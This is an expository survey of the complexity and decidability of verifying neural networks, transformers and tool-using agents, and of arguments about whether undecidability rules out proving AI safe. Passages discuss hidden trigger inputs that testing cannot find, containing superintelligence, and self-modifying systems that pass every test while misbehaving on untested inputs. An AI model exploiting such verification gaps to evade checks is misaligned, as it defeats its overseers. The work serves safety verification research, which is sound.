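As with other bounded problems, writing the limit T in unary makes the input long enough that a polynomial-time algorithm can simulate the network for T steps. If some starting point leads to the bad region, then so does one whose coordinates are fractions with polynomially many digits. An algorithm can check such a point by running the network from it, so the problem is in NP.

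When the limit is written in binary, the run can be exponentially longer than the question. The digits of the starting point can then contain an exponentially long input for the machine, and an algorithm must find the right input. This is why the problem is complete for NEXP. If the Turing machine's input is already given, the corresponding problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time without guessing.

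In the proof for the case with no time limit, the network can start from a single encoded point, where the flag stays at 0. The proof also works for one fixed network that simulates a universal machine, so reachability remains undecidable even if we know every weight and only the starting point varies.

The NP-completeness result also applies to ordinary feedforward networks, because stacking T copies of the same network makes a deeper one. Researchers have known since 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, but the usual proofs use a separate neuron for each variable of a logic problem, which requires wide networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines how narrow a network can be before verification becomes easy. Its construction stores all the variables in the digits of a single input and uses a narrow, deep network to read them one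 at a time.

With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, and it has polynomially many straight pieces. At width 4, verification is NP-complete for inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. At width 3, it is NP-complete if the inputs must be valid codes, but the case of arbitrary inputs is open, as is width 2. Limiting the width to a small constant is therefore not enough to make verification easy, unless the constant is very small.

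Bournez and colleagues also extend their classification to discretised neural differential equations with five variables. Their result applies to the points that a particular numerical method produces with a step size of 1, which can differ from the equation's exact solution. It is still unknown whether exact solutions of this type of equation can simulate a Turing machine.

### Smooth activation functions

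Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh in place of ReLU, and exact questions about them can involve equations that no known method is sure to solve. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance δ. The answer must be "yes" if some output lies within δ of the bad region and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. Otherwise, any answer is acceptable.

They prove that this problem is NP-complete for feedforward networks of width 6 with any common smooth activation function, including tanh, the sigmoid and GELU, and for repeated networks with a unary time limit. The proof converts the width-4 ReLU network one layer at a time. Four neurons approximately copy the existing numbers, and the two extra neurons approximate ReLU. The approximation errors grow with each repetition, but with a unary limit, polynomially many extra digits of precision keep them small enough. With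 a binary limit, the number of digits would be doubly exponential, so it remains open whether the problem is NEXP-hard in that case.

The tolerance applies only to the final output. It does not allow noise at every step, as in the definition of a robust system.

Repeated networks with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) can also have undecidable behaviour if the arithmetic is exact. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, built a universal network in which one neuron rises above 3/4 if the simulated machine halts and otherwise stays below 1/4. Unlike a clipped neuron, a sigmoid neuron never turns a slightly wrong bit back into exactly 0 or 1, so small errors in one part of the network spread to every other part. To handle these errors, they stored information in the timing of several "alarm clocks", which ring at regular intervals. Between alarms,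 the part of the network that controls the computation returns to a resting state and keeps no information, which gives the network time to repair its stored data. Simulating a machine that halts after T steps may take exponentially many steps in T.

### Stability

Reachability questions ask whether some path enters a region. Engineers who design control systems often want to know something about every path, such as whether the system always returns to rest. A saturated linear system has the form

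xₜ₊₁ = σ(Axₜ),

where A is a matrix of rational numbers and σ now clips each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. This is a recurrent network without biases. It is globally asymptotically stable if every path converges to the origin and paths that start close enough to the origin remain close to it.

In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) proved that no algorithm can decide for every matrix A whether the corresponding saturated linear system is stable, as Eduardo Sontag had conjectured. The ordinary halting problem was not enough for their proof because it concerns a single starting configuration. They instead used Philip Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration. From this they showed that no algorithm can decide whether a system made of linear pieces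 has a path that stays in a given hyperplane forever, and then translated that question into one about stability.

The clipping makes the problem undecidable. Without it, the system is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has magnitude less than 1, which is easy to check. The clipped system behaves the same way near the origin, so stability there is decidable too. Stability is also decidable for the whole clipped system if A is symmetric.

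Blondel and colleagues describe a procedure that can confirm every stable system. It checks the eigenvalues of A, then computes the image of the cube of all possible states after 1, 2, 3, … steps, stopping if the image lies strictly inside the cube. From then on no coordinate is clipped, so the eigenvalues guarantee that every path converges to the origin. Stability is therefore semi-decidable, but instability is not. The reverse is true of safety, where a search can confirm every unsafe system.

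No computable function of the number of variables can limit how long the procedure runs. In some of these systems, every path reaches the origin exactly and stays there. A purely linear system with n variables and this property takes at most n steps to reach the origin. Blondel and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many n, some clipped system with n variables and this property takes more than 2ⁿ steps, and that the same holds for any other computable function of n. Looking for cycles does not identify every unstable system, because some have no repeating path except the origin.

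### Rounding errors and trained networks

All these undecidability proofs need exact arithmetic. Removing a symbol from the tape multiplies any error in the stored number by 4. Standard double-precision arithmetic stores 53 significant bits, and an error of 2⁻⁵³ grows to 2⁻⁵³ × 4²⁶ = 1/2 after 26 removals. That is twice the gap between a code that starts with 1 and one that starts with 3, so the stored number no longer identifies the symbol being read.

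Counting bits gives the same limit, because each symbol takes two bits and a 53-bit number has room for 26 of them. If the tape fits, no rounding occurs, so the network can run correctly for any number of steps. Many neural networks use much less precision. A number in the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, has 8 significant bits, enough for four symbols.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) generalizes this relationship between precision and memory. If a recurrent network stores each number in s bits and reads an input of length n, a Turing machine can simulate it with memory proportional to the larger of s and log n.

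More precision only delays the problem. Bournez and colleagues calculate that a simulation accurate for k steps needs a precision of about 4⁻ᵏ, so no fixed precision is enough for every k. Kilian and Siegelmann call their network "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding, and warn that we cannot assume in advance that a rounding error, however small, will leave a network's long-run behaviour unchanged.

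Verification is still hard with rounding, because a wide network can store one bit per neuron instead of packing a whole tape into one number. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1, and ReLU(1 − a) flips a. These gates are exact even at low precision. A recurrent network built from them can repeatedly apply any Boolean circuit to its own output, so reachability at fixed precision, though decidable, is still PSPACE-hard.

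The networks in these proofs also differ from trained ones because their designers choose every weight so that the network simulates a particular Turing machine. None of the proofs shows that training ever produces such weights. Practical verification tools tend to slow down as networks get deeper, which fits the theory, but Bournez and colleagues say their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how these tools perform on trained networks.

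They suggest that width may matter less than whether the network stretches distances and how many neurons are on for some inputs in the box and off for others. A network must stretch distances to bring hidden digits to the front, and they believe that networks that never stretch distances avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases. Each neuron that is on for some inputs and off for others can double the number of patterns to check. Their results do not cover softmax or attention, which distinguish transformers from the networks described here.

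## Transformers and language-model agents

Most language models are transformers, which represent text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, often adding a positional encoding that depends on the token's place in the sequence. It then applies several layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, and then a small feedforward network processes each position separately.

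In the attention step, each position i computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ scores how relevant position j is to position i. A weighting function turns the scores into weights wⱼ that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average Σ wⱼvⱼ. A layer can have several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

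Real models use softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score. Theorists often replace it with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. For the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7, an example from Bollig, softmax gives weights of about 0.01, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.48. Average-hard attention splits the weight evenly between the two 7s, while unique-hard attention puts it all on one of them, such as the leftmost. Masking lets each position attend to only part of the text, usually the part before it.

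What an algorithm can decide about a transformer depends on how people use it:

- A single pass over an input of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm can try them all.
- An encoder reads an input of any length and gives one answer, so it has infinitely many possible inputs.
- A decoder adds a token to the end of its text and then reads the text again, so even one input can lead to an endless run.
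- An agent also uses external memory or other programs, so it can keep information that no longer fits in its text.

### Encoders that check a tiling

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the satisfiability problem for encoders, which is to decide whether a given encoder T accepts at least one input w, meaning that T(w) = 1. Many safety questions take this form. For example, an encoder might be required to accept a message only if a value follows every key. It breaks this rule if it accepts some message in which a key has no value. Like unsafety in general, satisfiability is semi-decidable.

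They proved that it is undecidable for a class of encoders with average-hard attention, small ReLU networks, and a positional encoding that contains the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. The proof is a reduction from a tiling problem in which tiles fill a triangle with one place in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Rules specify which tiles can be next to each other in a row or column, and which must come first and last. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether some triangle satisfies them, because the rows can represent successive configurations of a Turing machine. Each row needs only one more place than the row before, because the machine's head can reach only one new square per step.

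The encoder's input lists the tiles row by row: t₀₀, t₁₀, t₁₁, t₂₀, t₂₁, t₂₂, and so on. Four layers can check the whole list:

- Layers 1 and 2 work out each tile's row and column from its position in the list.
- Layer 3 has three attention heads. At each tile, they find the previous tile, the next tile, and the tile in the same column of the next row, which is r + 1 places further on for a tile in row r. A small network then checks these tiles against the rules.
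- Layer 4 looks for any position where a check failed. If there is none, the encoder outputs 1.

The encoder therefore accepts some input exactly when a valid tiling exists. It only checks the record of a finished Turing machine run and never runs the machine itself. Whether it accepts any input is undecidable because these records can be arbitrarily long.

The numbers in the proof grow only polynomially with the input length n, so O(log n) bits are enough to store them exactly. Satisfiability therefore remains undecidable at this "logarithmic precision". For an input of a million tokens, the largest sum of positions is about 5 × 10¹¹, which fits in 39 bits. The recurrent networks of Siegelmann and Sontag, by comparison, need two bits for every symbol on the tape.

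The problem becomes decidable if the question includes a maximum input length. It is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary, as with the repeated ReLU networks.

Fixed precision also makes satisfiability decidable. If the positional encoding repeats with a fixed period, the problem is in NEXP, for softmax as well as hard attention. Because fixed precision allows only finitely many values, a very long input must contain sections that make no difference to the output. Removing such a section leaves the encodings of the other tokens unchanged if its length is a multiple of the period. An encoder that accepts at least one input therefore accepts one of at most exponential length.

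With arbitrary positional encodings, the fixed-precision problem is still decidable but NEXP-hard. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange did not prove the same hardness for periodic encodings. The encoder in their proof must reject inputs that are too long, which seems to require an exponentially long period.

### Softmax attention and polynomial equations

The tiling proof uses hard attention, so it left open whether satisfiability is also undecidable for softmax attention. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it is, even for encoders with two attention layers and no positional encodings or masking.

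Such an encoder cannot detect the order of its tokens, so it cannot check a tiling, but it can count. When all the scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight, so attention computes an ordinary average. For example, the input aab followed by an end marker has four tokens. Averaging a value that is 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere gives 2/4. The next step keeps this average at each b and replaces it with 0 elsewhere by computing ReLU(u − (1 − v)), where u is the average and v is 1 at each b and 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives 1/8, which is (2 × 1)/4², the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length.

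An encoder can repeat these steps to compute any polynomial in the token counts, divided by a power of the length, and test whether it is zero. It then accepts some input exactly when the polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers. Whether such a solution exists is undecidable, as it is for integers. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones, and logarithmic precision is again enough. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), the case of one softmax layer is still open.

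Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also trained softmax encoders to recognise strings in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. After training on strings of up to 500 letters, the encoders were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same lengths and at least 94% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. Training can therefore find weights that approximate some nonlinear functions of token counts, but these functions are much simpler than the polynomials needed to encode a Turing machine.

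### Fixed precision and very long triggers

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied transformers with unique-hard attention, in which the precision does not grow with the input. These transformers have no positional encodings and get information about order only from masking and from whether ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost position. Two problems about them are EXPSPACE-complete:

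- emptiness, which asks whether a transformer accepts no input at all, and so is satisfiability with the answers reversed;
- equivalence, which asks whether two transformers, such as a model and a compressed copy, accept exactly the same inputs.

The hardness proof also uses tilings, but the input labels each tile with its column number in binary. With four-bit labels, a row has the form

0000 a₁ # 0001 a₂ # 0010 a₃ # … # 1111 a₁₆ #

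At each # sign, an attention head finds the previous # and checks that the column number has gone up by one. Another head finds the most recent tile with the same column number, which is the tile in that column of the previous row. With n-bit column numbers, each row can have 2ⁿ tiles, enough to represent a Turing machine with 2ⁿ tape squares. The number of rows has no limit.

Such a machine can hold a counter of about 2ⁿ bits and run through all its values before it accepts. The shortest input the transformer accepts then has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. This lower bound is about 4 billion tokens for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

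If accepting an input represents producing a harmful output, the accepted input is a trigger, and testing shorter inputs will never reveal it. Each of these transformers is equivalent to a finite automaton of at most doubly exponential size, and an automaton that accepts anything accepts some input no longer than its number of states. This gives a computable test length that is always enough, but nobody could run tests that long.

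Nobody could submit such a long trigger either. A trigger short enough to use can still be hard to find because there are so many possible inputs. If the trigger is, say, a particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random ten-token test has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of finding it. Someone with access to the model's weights may do better than guessing. But since the bounded problem is NP-complete for the idealised encoders, no method can be fast for all of them unless P equals NP.

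Bergsträßer and colleagues relate this difficulty to how compactly transformers can describe sets of inputs. For some small transformers, the smallest equivalent recurrent network at fixed precision is exponentially larger, and the smallest equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger. Checking whether an automaton accepts any input is easy, but the automaton equivalent to a transformer may be far too large to construct.

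EXPSPACE-hardness is consistent with the NEXP bound for periodic encodings because the two types of transformer represent order differently. In the periodic encoders, attention covers the whole input, and a token's encoding gives only its place in a repeating cycle, so we can remove some long sections of the input without changing the output. Heads with masking and rightmost tie-breaking can find the most recent token of a given kind, and removing a section may change which token that is. If every head attends only to earlier positions and ties always go to the leftmost one, the problem is in NEXP.

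| Transformer | Precision | Attention | Information about position | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | logarithmic | average-hard | i and 0 + 1 + … + i | undecidable |
| Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues | logarithmic | softmax | none | undecidable |
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | fixed | softmax or average-hard | periodic encoding | in NEXP |
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | fixed | softmax or average-hard | any encoding | decidable, NEXP-hard |
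| Bergsträßer and colleagues | fixed | unique-hard | masking, either tie-breaking rule | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | fixed | unique-hard | earlier positions only, leftmost ties | in NEXP |

### Decoders that record their own computation

The encoders in these proofs check a record they are given, but a decoder can write the record itself because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer.

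Transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. Without a chain of thought, they are much weaker. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that nearly all known results place them in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with polynomially many gates.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that a transformer with an encoder and a decoder can simulate any Turing machine. At each step, the decoder outputs a vector that contains the machine's state and the symbol under its head. To find the next symbol, the decoder computes the head's new position from all the past moves, finds the last time the head was there, and copies the symbol the machine wrote then. If the head has never been there, the symbol is blank. Because the decoder can recover symbols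 from the history of the run, it does not need to store the whole tape in the digits of one number.

The proof by Pérez and colleagues assumes hard attention and exact fractions, and feeds whole vectors back into the decoder instead of tokens. At fixed precision there are only finitely many positional encodings, so adding them to the tokens only creates a larger alphabet. Pérez and colleagues show that their transformer then cannot distinguish between inputs that contain the same symbols in the same proportions, so it is not universal.

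*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes a decoder that is closer to a real language model. The decoder writes ordinary tokens, has no separate encoder and needs only logarithmic precision. Each token records one step of the Turing machine, including the new state, the symbols written and the head movements, so simulating t steps takes t tokens, plus those needed to write the output.

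To find the last visit to a square, this decoder must compare numbers computed at different positions. Attention computes averages, so the number 3 might appear as 3/5 at position 5 and as 3/8 at position 8. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a "layer-norm hash", which takes x/i and 1/i at position i and scales the vector

(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

to length 1. For x = 3, the result is (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20 at every position. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when they represent the same number, so hard attention can find the match.

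These decoders can solve exactly the problems in P when given a polynomial number of steps. The simulation assumes average-hard attention, masking that hides each position from itself, and a slightly generalised version of the standard rescaling step called layer normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the simulation does not show that transformers can learn to use the extra steps effectively.

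*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first universality proof for softmax decoders. It is unclear how softmax could find the position of a Turing machine's head, but softmax can count, so the proof uses a decoder to simulate a counter machine instead. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers, which it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Each token records one operation, so the decoder can work out a counter's value by counting the tokens that changed it. To handle every kind of input, the decoder also needs relative positional encodings, which adjust attention scores according to how two tokens' positions are related. Without them, it cannot recognise palindromes.

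*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that this simulation is exponentially slower than the Turing machine and needs precision proportional to the machine's running time. The same paper tests how well such theories predict what transformers learn. Results that assume logarithmic precision suggest that more precise arithmetic should help, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had a negligible effect.

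If a decoder simulates a universal machine, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the decoder will ever write a given token. This result holds only if the decoder can reread text of unlimited length.

### A model with a limited window

Real models can read only a limited number of tokens at once, known as the context window. Consider a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of one million. The number of possible full windows is

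100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000,

and shorter texts add only about 0.001% to this.

Suppose that the model always chooses the most likely token and drops the oldest token when the window is full. The contents of the window then determine what comes next, so the model is a finite-state system, and its output must begin to repeat within about 10^5,000,000 tokens. An algorithm can therefore decide whether it will ever write a given phrase, however long it runs. (If the software also stores vectors computed from tokens that have left the window, there are more states, but still finitely many.)

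A full context window takes up only about two megabytes, but nobody could check every possible window. A trillion computers, each checking a trillion windows per second for a trillion years, would get through only about 3 × 10⁴³ of them.

Models often choose tokens at random instead, using the probabilities given by softmax. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, unless rounding or a cut-off sets it to zero, so almost any text is possible. Asking how likely the model is to write a forbidden phrase is then more useful than asking whether it ever could.

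The universality proofs do not apply to a model with a limited context window. If each token records one step of a Turing machine, a window of a million tokens can hold at most a million steps before the earliest ones are lost.

### External memory and tools

An agent can save text to a file before the text leaves its context window and read it again later. If the storage is unlimited, the agent is no longer a finite-state system. Merrill and Sabharwal mention a 2023 proof by Dale Schuurmans that a language model with external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine. Schuurmans used an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM, without changing its weights. He stored the machine's tape in the external memory and used prompts to have the model carry out each step.

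The proof assumes that the memory is unlimited and that the model always replies correctly. But each reply is simple to produce, because the model does not need to find the right place in a long history. A universal machine can have a short table of rules, so it may be practical to check the model's reply in every case the table covers. Even if all the replies are correct, it is undecidable whether the whole system ever reaches a given state, because the starting contents of the memory can encode any program.

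A tool that runs arbitrary programs can make an agent's behaviour undecidable even if the model does almost nothing. For example, an agent might always run the program in a certain file and send an email when the program finishes. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the agent will ever send the email, because that would solve the halting problem. Verifying the model's decisions would not help, because they are the same whatever program the file contains.

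Real storage is finite. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10¹² bits, so it has about 10^2,400,000,000,000 possible states, compared with 10^5,000,000 for the context window. If the agent and its tools can use only this disk and a fixed amount of working memory, and receive no outside input, their behaviour is still decidable in principle. But if the agent can rent more storage, or post text online and retrieve it later, the disk no longer limits how much the agent can store.

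## Does undecidability show that AI systems cannot be proved safe?

An agent with unlimited storage can run any program, so no algorithm can predict everything that such agents will do. Several researchers have used results of this kind to argue that nobody can prove a general AI system safe. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. Safety is a non-trivial semantic property. It depends on what a program does, and some programs are safe while others are not.
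2. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program.
3. A general AI system can run any program.
4. Therefore, nobody can prove that a general AI system is safe.

### Versions of the argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this argument. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) determines, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D harms humans. The paper defines a program, HaltHarm, that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then harms humans. Running T is harmless in itself, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no algorithm can compute Harm.

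To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligent system can simulate a universal Turing machine, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that total containment is impossible. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

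In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) define alignment with a judge function J(i, o), which returns 1 if the output o is acceptable for the input i. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every i. They use Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide this for every model, but they do not conclude that safe AI is impossible. They recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties and making sure that the systems halt.

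*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, March 2026) describes two separate barriers to verification. First, verification is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for universal transformers. Second, a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs. The paper concludes that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. It adds that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not strictly universal, so NP-hardness, rather than undecidability, applies to them.

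In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to finite computers and self-modifying systems, and concludes that a system cannot be both fully general and certifiably safe over time. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

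The undecidability argument depends little on the premise that safety is a semantic property. Rice's theorem does not always cover an agent's actions, because they are part of a run, but the HaltHarm proof reduces directly from the halting problem and does not use the theorem. All these versions of the argument assume a formal definition of harm.

### One system instead of every program

In February 2021, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that developers need to verify one particular program, not all programs. No algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have formally verified software as complex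 as an operating system.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that existing verification methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, but a superintelligent system would have to handle the whole world. They also assume that the system can run any program, which seems to make verifying one system as hard as verifying them all. The halting problem is undecidable even for a single universal machine, so there can be an AI system for which no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether that input leads to harm.

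But whether the system is safe on every input is a different question. If no input led to harm, an algorithm that always answered "harmless" would be correct. The set of harmful inputs can therefore be undecidable only if the system is unsafe, and running the system on one of those inputs proves it unsafe. For example, an AI system that carries out every program it receives, including harmful ones, will do harm if given HaltHarm with a machine that halts immediately. If something prevents the programs it runs from doing harm, the system's safety no longer depends on whether they halt.

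CSER also suggests designing AI systems that do not run arbitrary programs. This would rule out many useful agents, which write and run their own code.

### A universal system with a provable limit

A system can run any program and still have a provable limit on what it does. Take a universal interpreter, which runs any program on any input, and pass its output through a filter that deletes every 0 and leaves all other symbols unchanged. The combined system never emits a 0. We can prove this from the filter alone, because for each symbol it receives, it emits either nothing or a symbol other than 0. The proof holds for every program, whether or not it halts.

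The system is still universal, because a program can write any result using the remaining symbols. Most other questions about its output, such as whether it will ever emit a 1, are still undecidable. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints 0, but this machine's designer chose a structure that makes the answer obvious. So if the safety property is "never emits 0", the argument's premises are all true of this system and its conclusion is false.

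This proof works because the filter can recognise the forbidden symbol immediately and nothing can bypass the filter. If the danger lies in what a message means, deleting one symbol does little to help, because the program can express the same message in other symbols.

Melo and colleagues propose a more general filter, which runs the judge function on each output and replaces any unacceptable output with a default answer. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, which block potentially harmful outputs from language models but come with no proof because they rely on training. The judge can only examine a complete output, so Melo and colleagues require the model to halt. The filter that deletes 0s works even if the model never halts, because it acts on one symbol at a time and emitting nothing is always safe.

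### Requiring AI systems to halt

Melo and colleagues claim that making halting decidable for AI systems also makes their other non-trivial properties decidable, including alignment. This is true if inputs have a fixed length of L bits, because an algorithm can run the system on all 2ᴸ of them, but not if inputs can have any length.

Primitive recursive programs are a standard counterexample. They always halt, because the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins. They can still compute the function f used earlier to illustrate Rice's theorem, where f(n) is 0 if a program p halts on an input x within n steps and 1 otherwise. A loop that simulates n steps of p is enough. Deciding whether f ever outputs 0 is the halting problem, so if 0 is the forbidden output, no algorithm can decide whether any given primitive recursive program is safe on every input.

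A single time limit of T steps for all inputs is more useful than a guarantee of halting. A program can read at most T symbols of its input in T steps, so only finitely many cases need checking.

| Program | Is it safe on a given input? | Is it safe on every input? |
|---|---|---|
| may run forever | undecidable | undecidable |
| always halts, inputs of any length | decidable | undecidable |
| always halts, inputs of L bits | decidable | decidable, with up to 2ᴸ runs |
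| halts within T steps, binary inputs of any length | decidable | decidable, with about 2ᵀ runs |

Some programming languages guarantee that their programs halt. A reply to the online post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of Coq, which accepts a program only if it can verify that the program will halt. The software that runs a language model usually stops it after a maximum number of tokens. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent is no longer guaranteed to halt if it calls the model repeatedly in a loop with no limit. They suggest a counter that covers the whole agent.

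They also suggest keeping the system small enough to check, with at most around 2⁸⁰ cases rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ cases would take one computer about 38,000 years at a trillion checks per second, or a million such computers about two weeks.

They also propose giving the AI system a utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises U, but the verifier was supposed to establish whether a trained system pursues its intended objective. A counter outside the model avoids this problem. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

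### Every finite computer

Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite computers do not solve the problem either, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. First-order sentences are logical statements about individual objects and the relations between them.

The proof turns each Turing machine M into a sentence that describes a complete halting run on a finite grid of times and tape squares. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them.

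The paper concedes that safety is decidable for any single finite structure by exhaustive search, although the search may be intractable. Decidability in this sense is enough for a developer with one computer, or with computers up to a known size. Undecidability can arise when the question covers every finite structure, because their size has no limit and an unlimited supply of ever larger computers serves the same purpose as a Turing machine's endless tape.

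In Trakhtenbrot's theorem, the sentence can also vary. But for a particular design, one proof may cover every size. For example, Lamport's proof about a buffer with room for b messages does not depend on the value of b.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI system needs a guarantee for every configuration because it might modify itself into any of them. This reply works only for a system that can keep acquiring hardware. A program that rewrites itself on a fixed computer only changes the contents of that computer's memory, and an exhaustive search of the computer's finitely many states would already cover all the possible contents.

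### Reading the program instead of testing it

Agarwal's claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast depends partly on treating the system as a black box. The paper's main example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot tell them apart.

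But a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. For this class of systems, that verifier is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof considers only what the verifier can learn from the inputs it tests. Developers can read their models' weights, but for large networks that may not be enough, because verification is NP-hard.

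An experiment in the same paper shows what a verifier can prove by using a network's weights. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then used interval bound propagation to calculate limits on the output across all the points in a region at once. These limits proved that the output was at least 0.5 throughout a region covering 49% of the square. For regions covering 64% or more, they were too loose to show whether the same was true.

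Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result about any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs and approves the system if it behaves correctly on all of them. A self-modifying system can pass every test at every stage while always misbehaving on some untested input. This limits what testing can show. The paper also claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time must work this way, but a proof does not have to. For example, we can prove that a program that doubles an integer never outputs an odd number, without running the program on any input.

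### Safe systems that we cannot prove safe

For any given axioms of the usual kind, some safe systems cannot be proved safe. For ZFC, one example is the machine described earlier that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) asked whether the smallest machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle has around 10 states or closer to a million. That number is now known to be between 6 and 215. The lower limit comes from a computer-checked proof that settled the behaviour of all five-state machines.

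According to the bbchallenge wiki, Andrew Wade set the upper limit at 432 states in August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, it fell to 335, 254, 230 and then 215. The people who found the machines with 254 and 230 states used ChatGPT, and Claude helped to formalise the last three.

One way to make these machines smaller is to replace ZFC with a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. The theory behind the 230-state machine seems to need only one axiom schema, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. The true threshold may be much lower. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson considered conjecturing that it is 7, 8 or 9 states.

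Whether a machine can be proved safe depends on the axioms used. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer shared news of a 192-state machine that halts if and only if a set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. But ZFC, the standard set theory, can prove that the machine never halts, because it can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

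A trained AI system can be like one of these machines, with its safety independent of ZFC, only if it has no limit on its storage. A system with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so a complete list of the states it can reach, including those that outside inputs make possible, would prove whether it is safe. The list might be far too long for anyone to write, but its existence means that ZFC can settle the question.

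An agent with unlimited storage and a tool for running code could meet this condition. If someone tells it to run the 215-state machine and send an email when the machine halts, ZFC cannot prove that the agent will never send the email. The difficulty comes from the program the agent receives, not from anything it learned in training.

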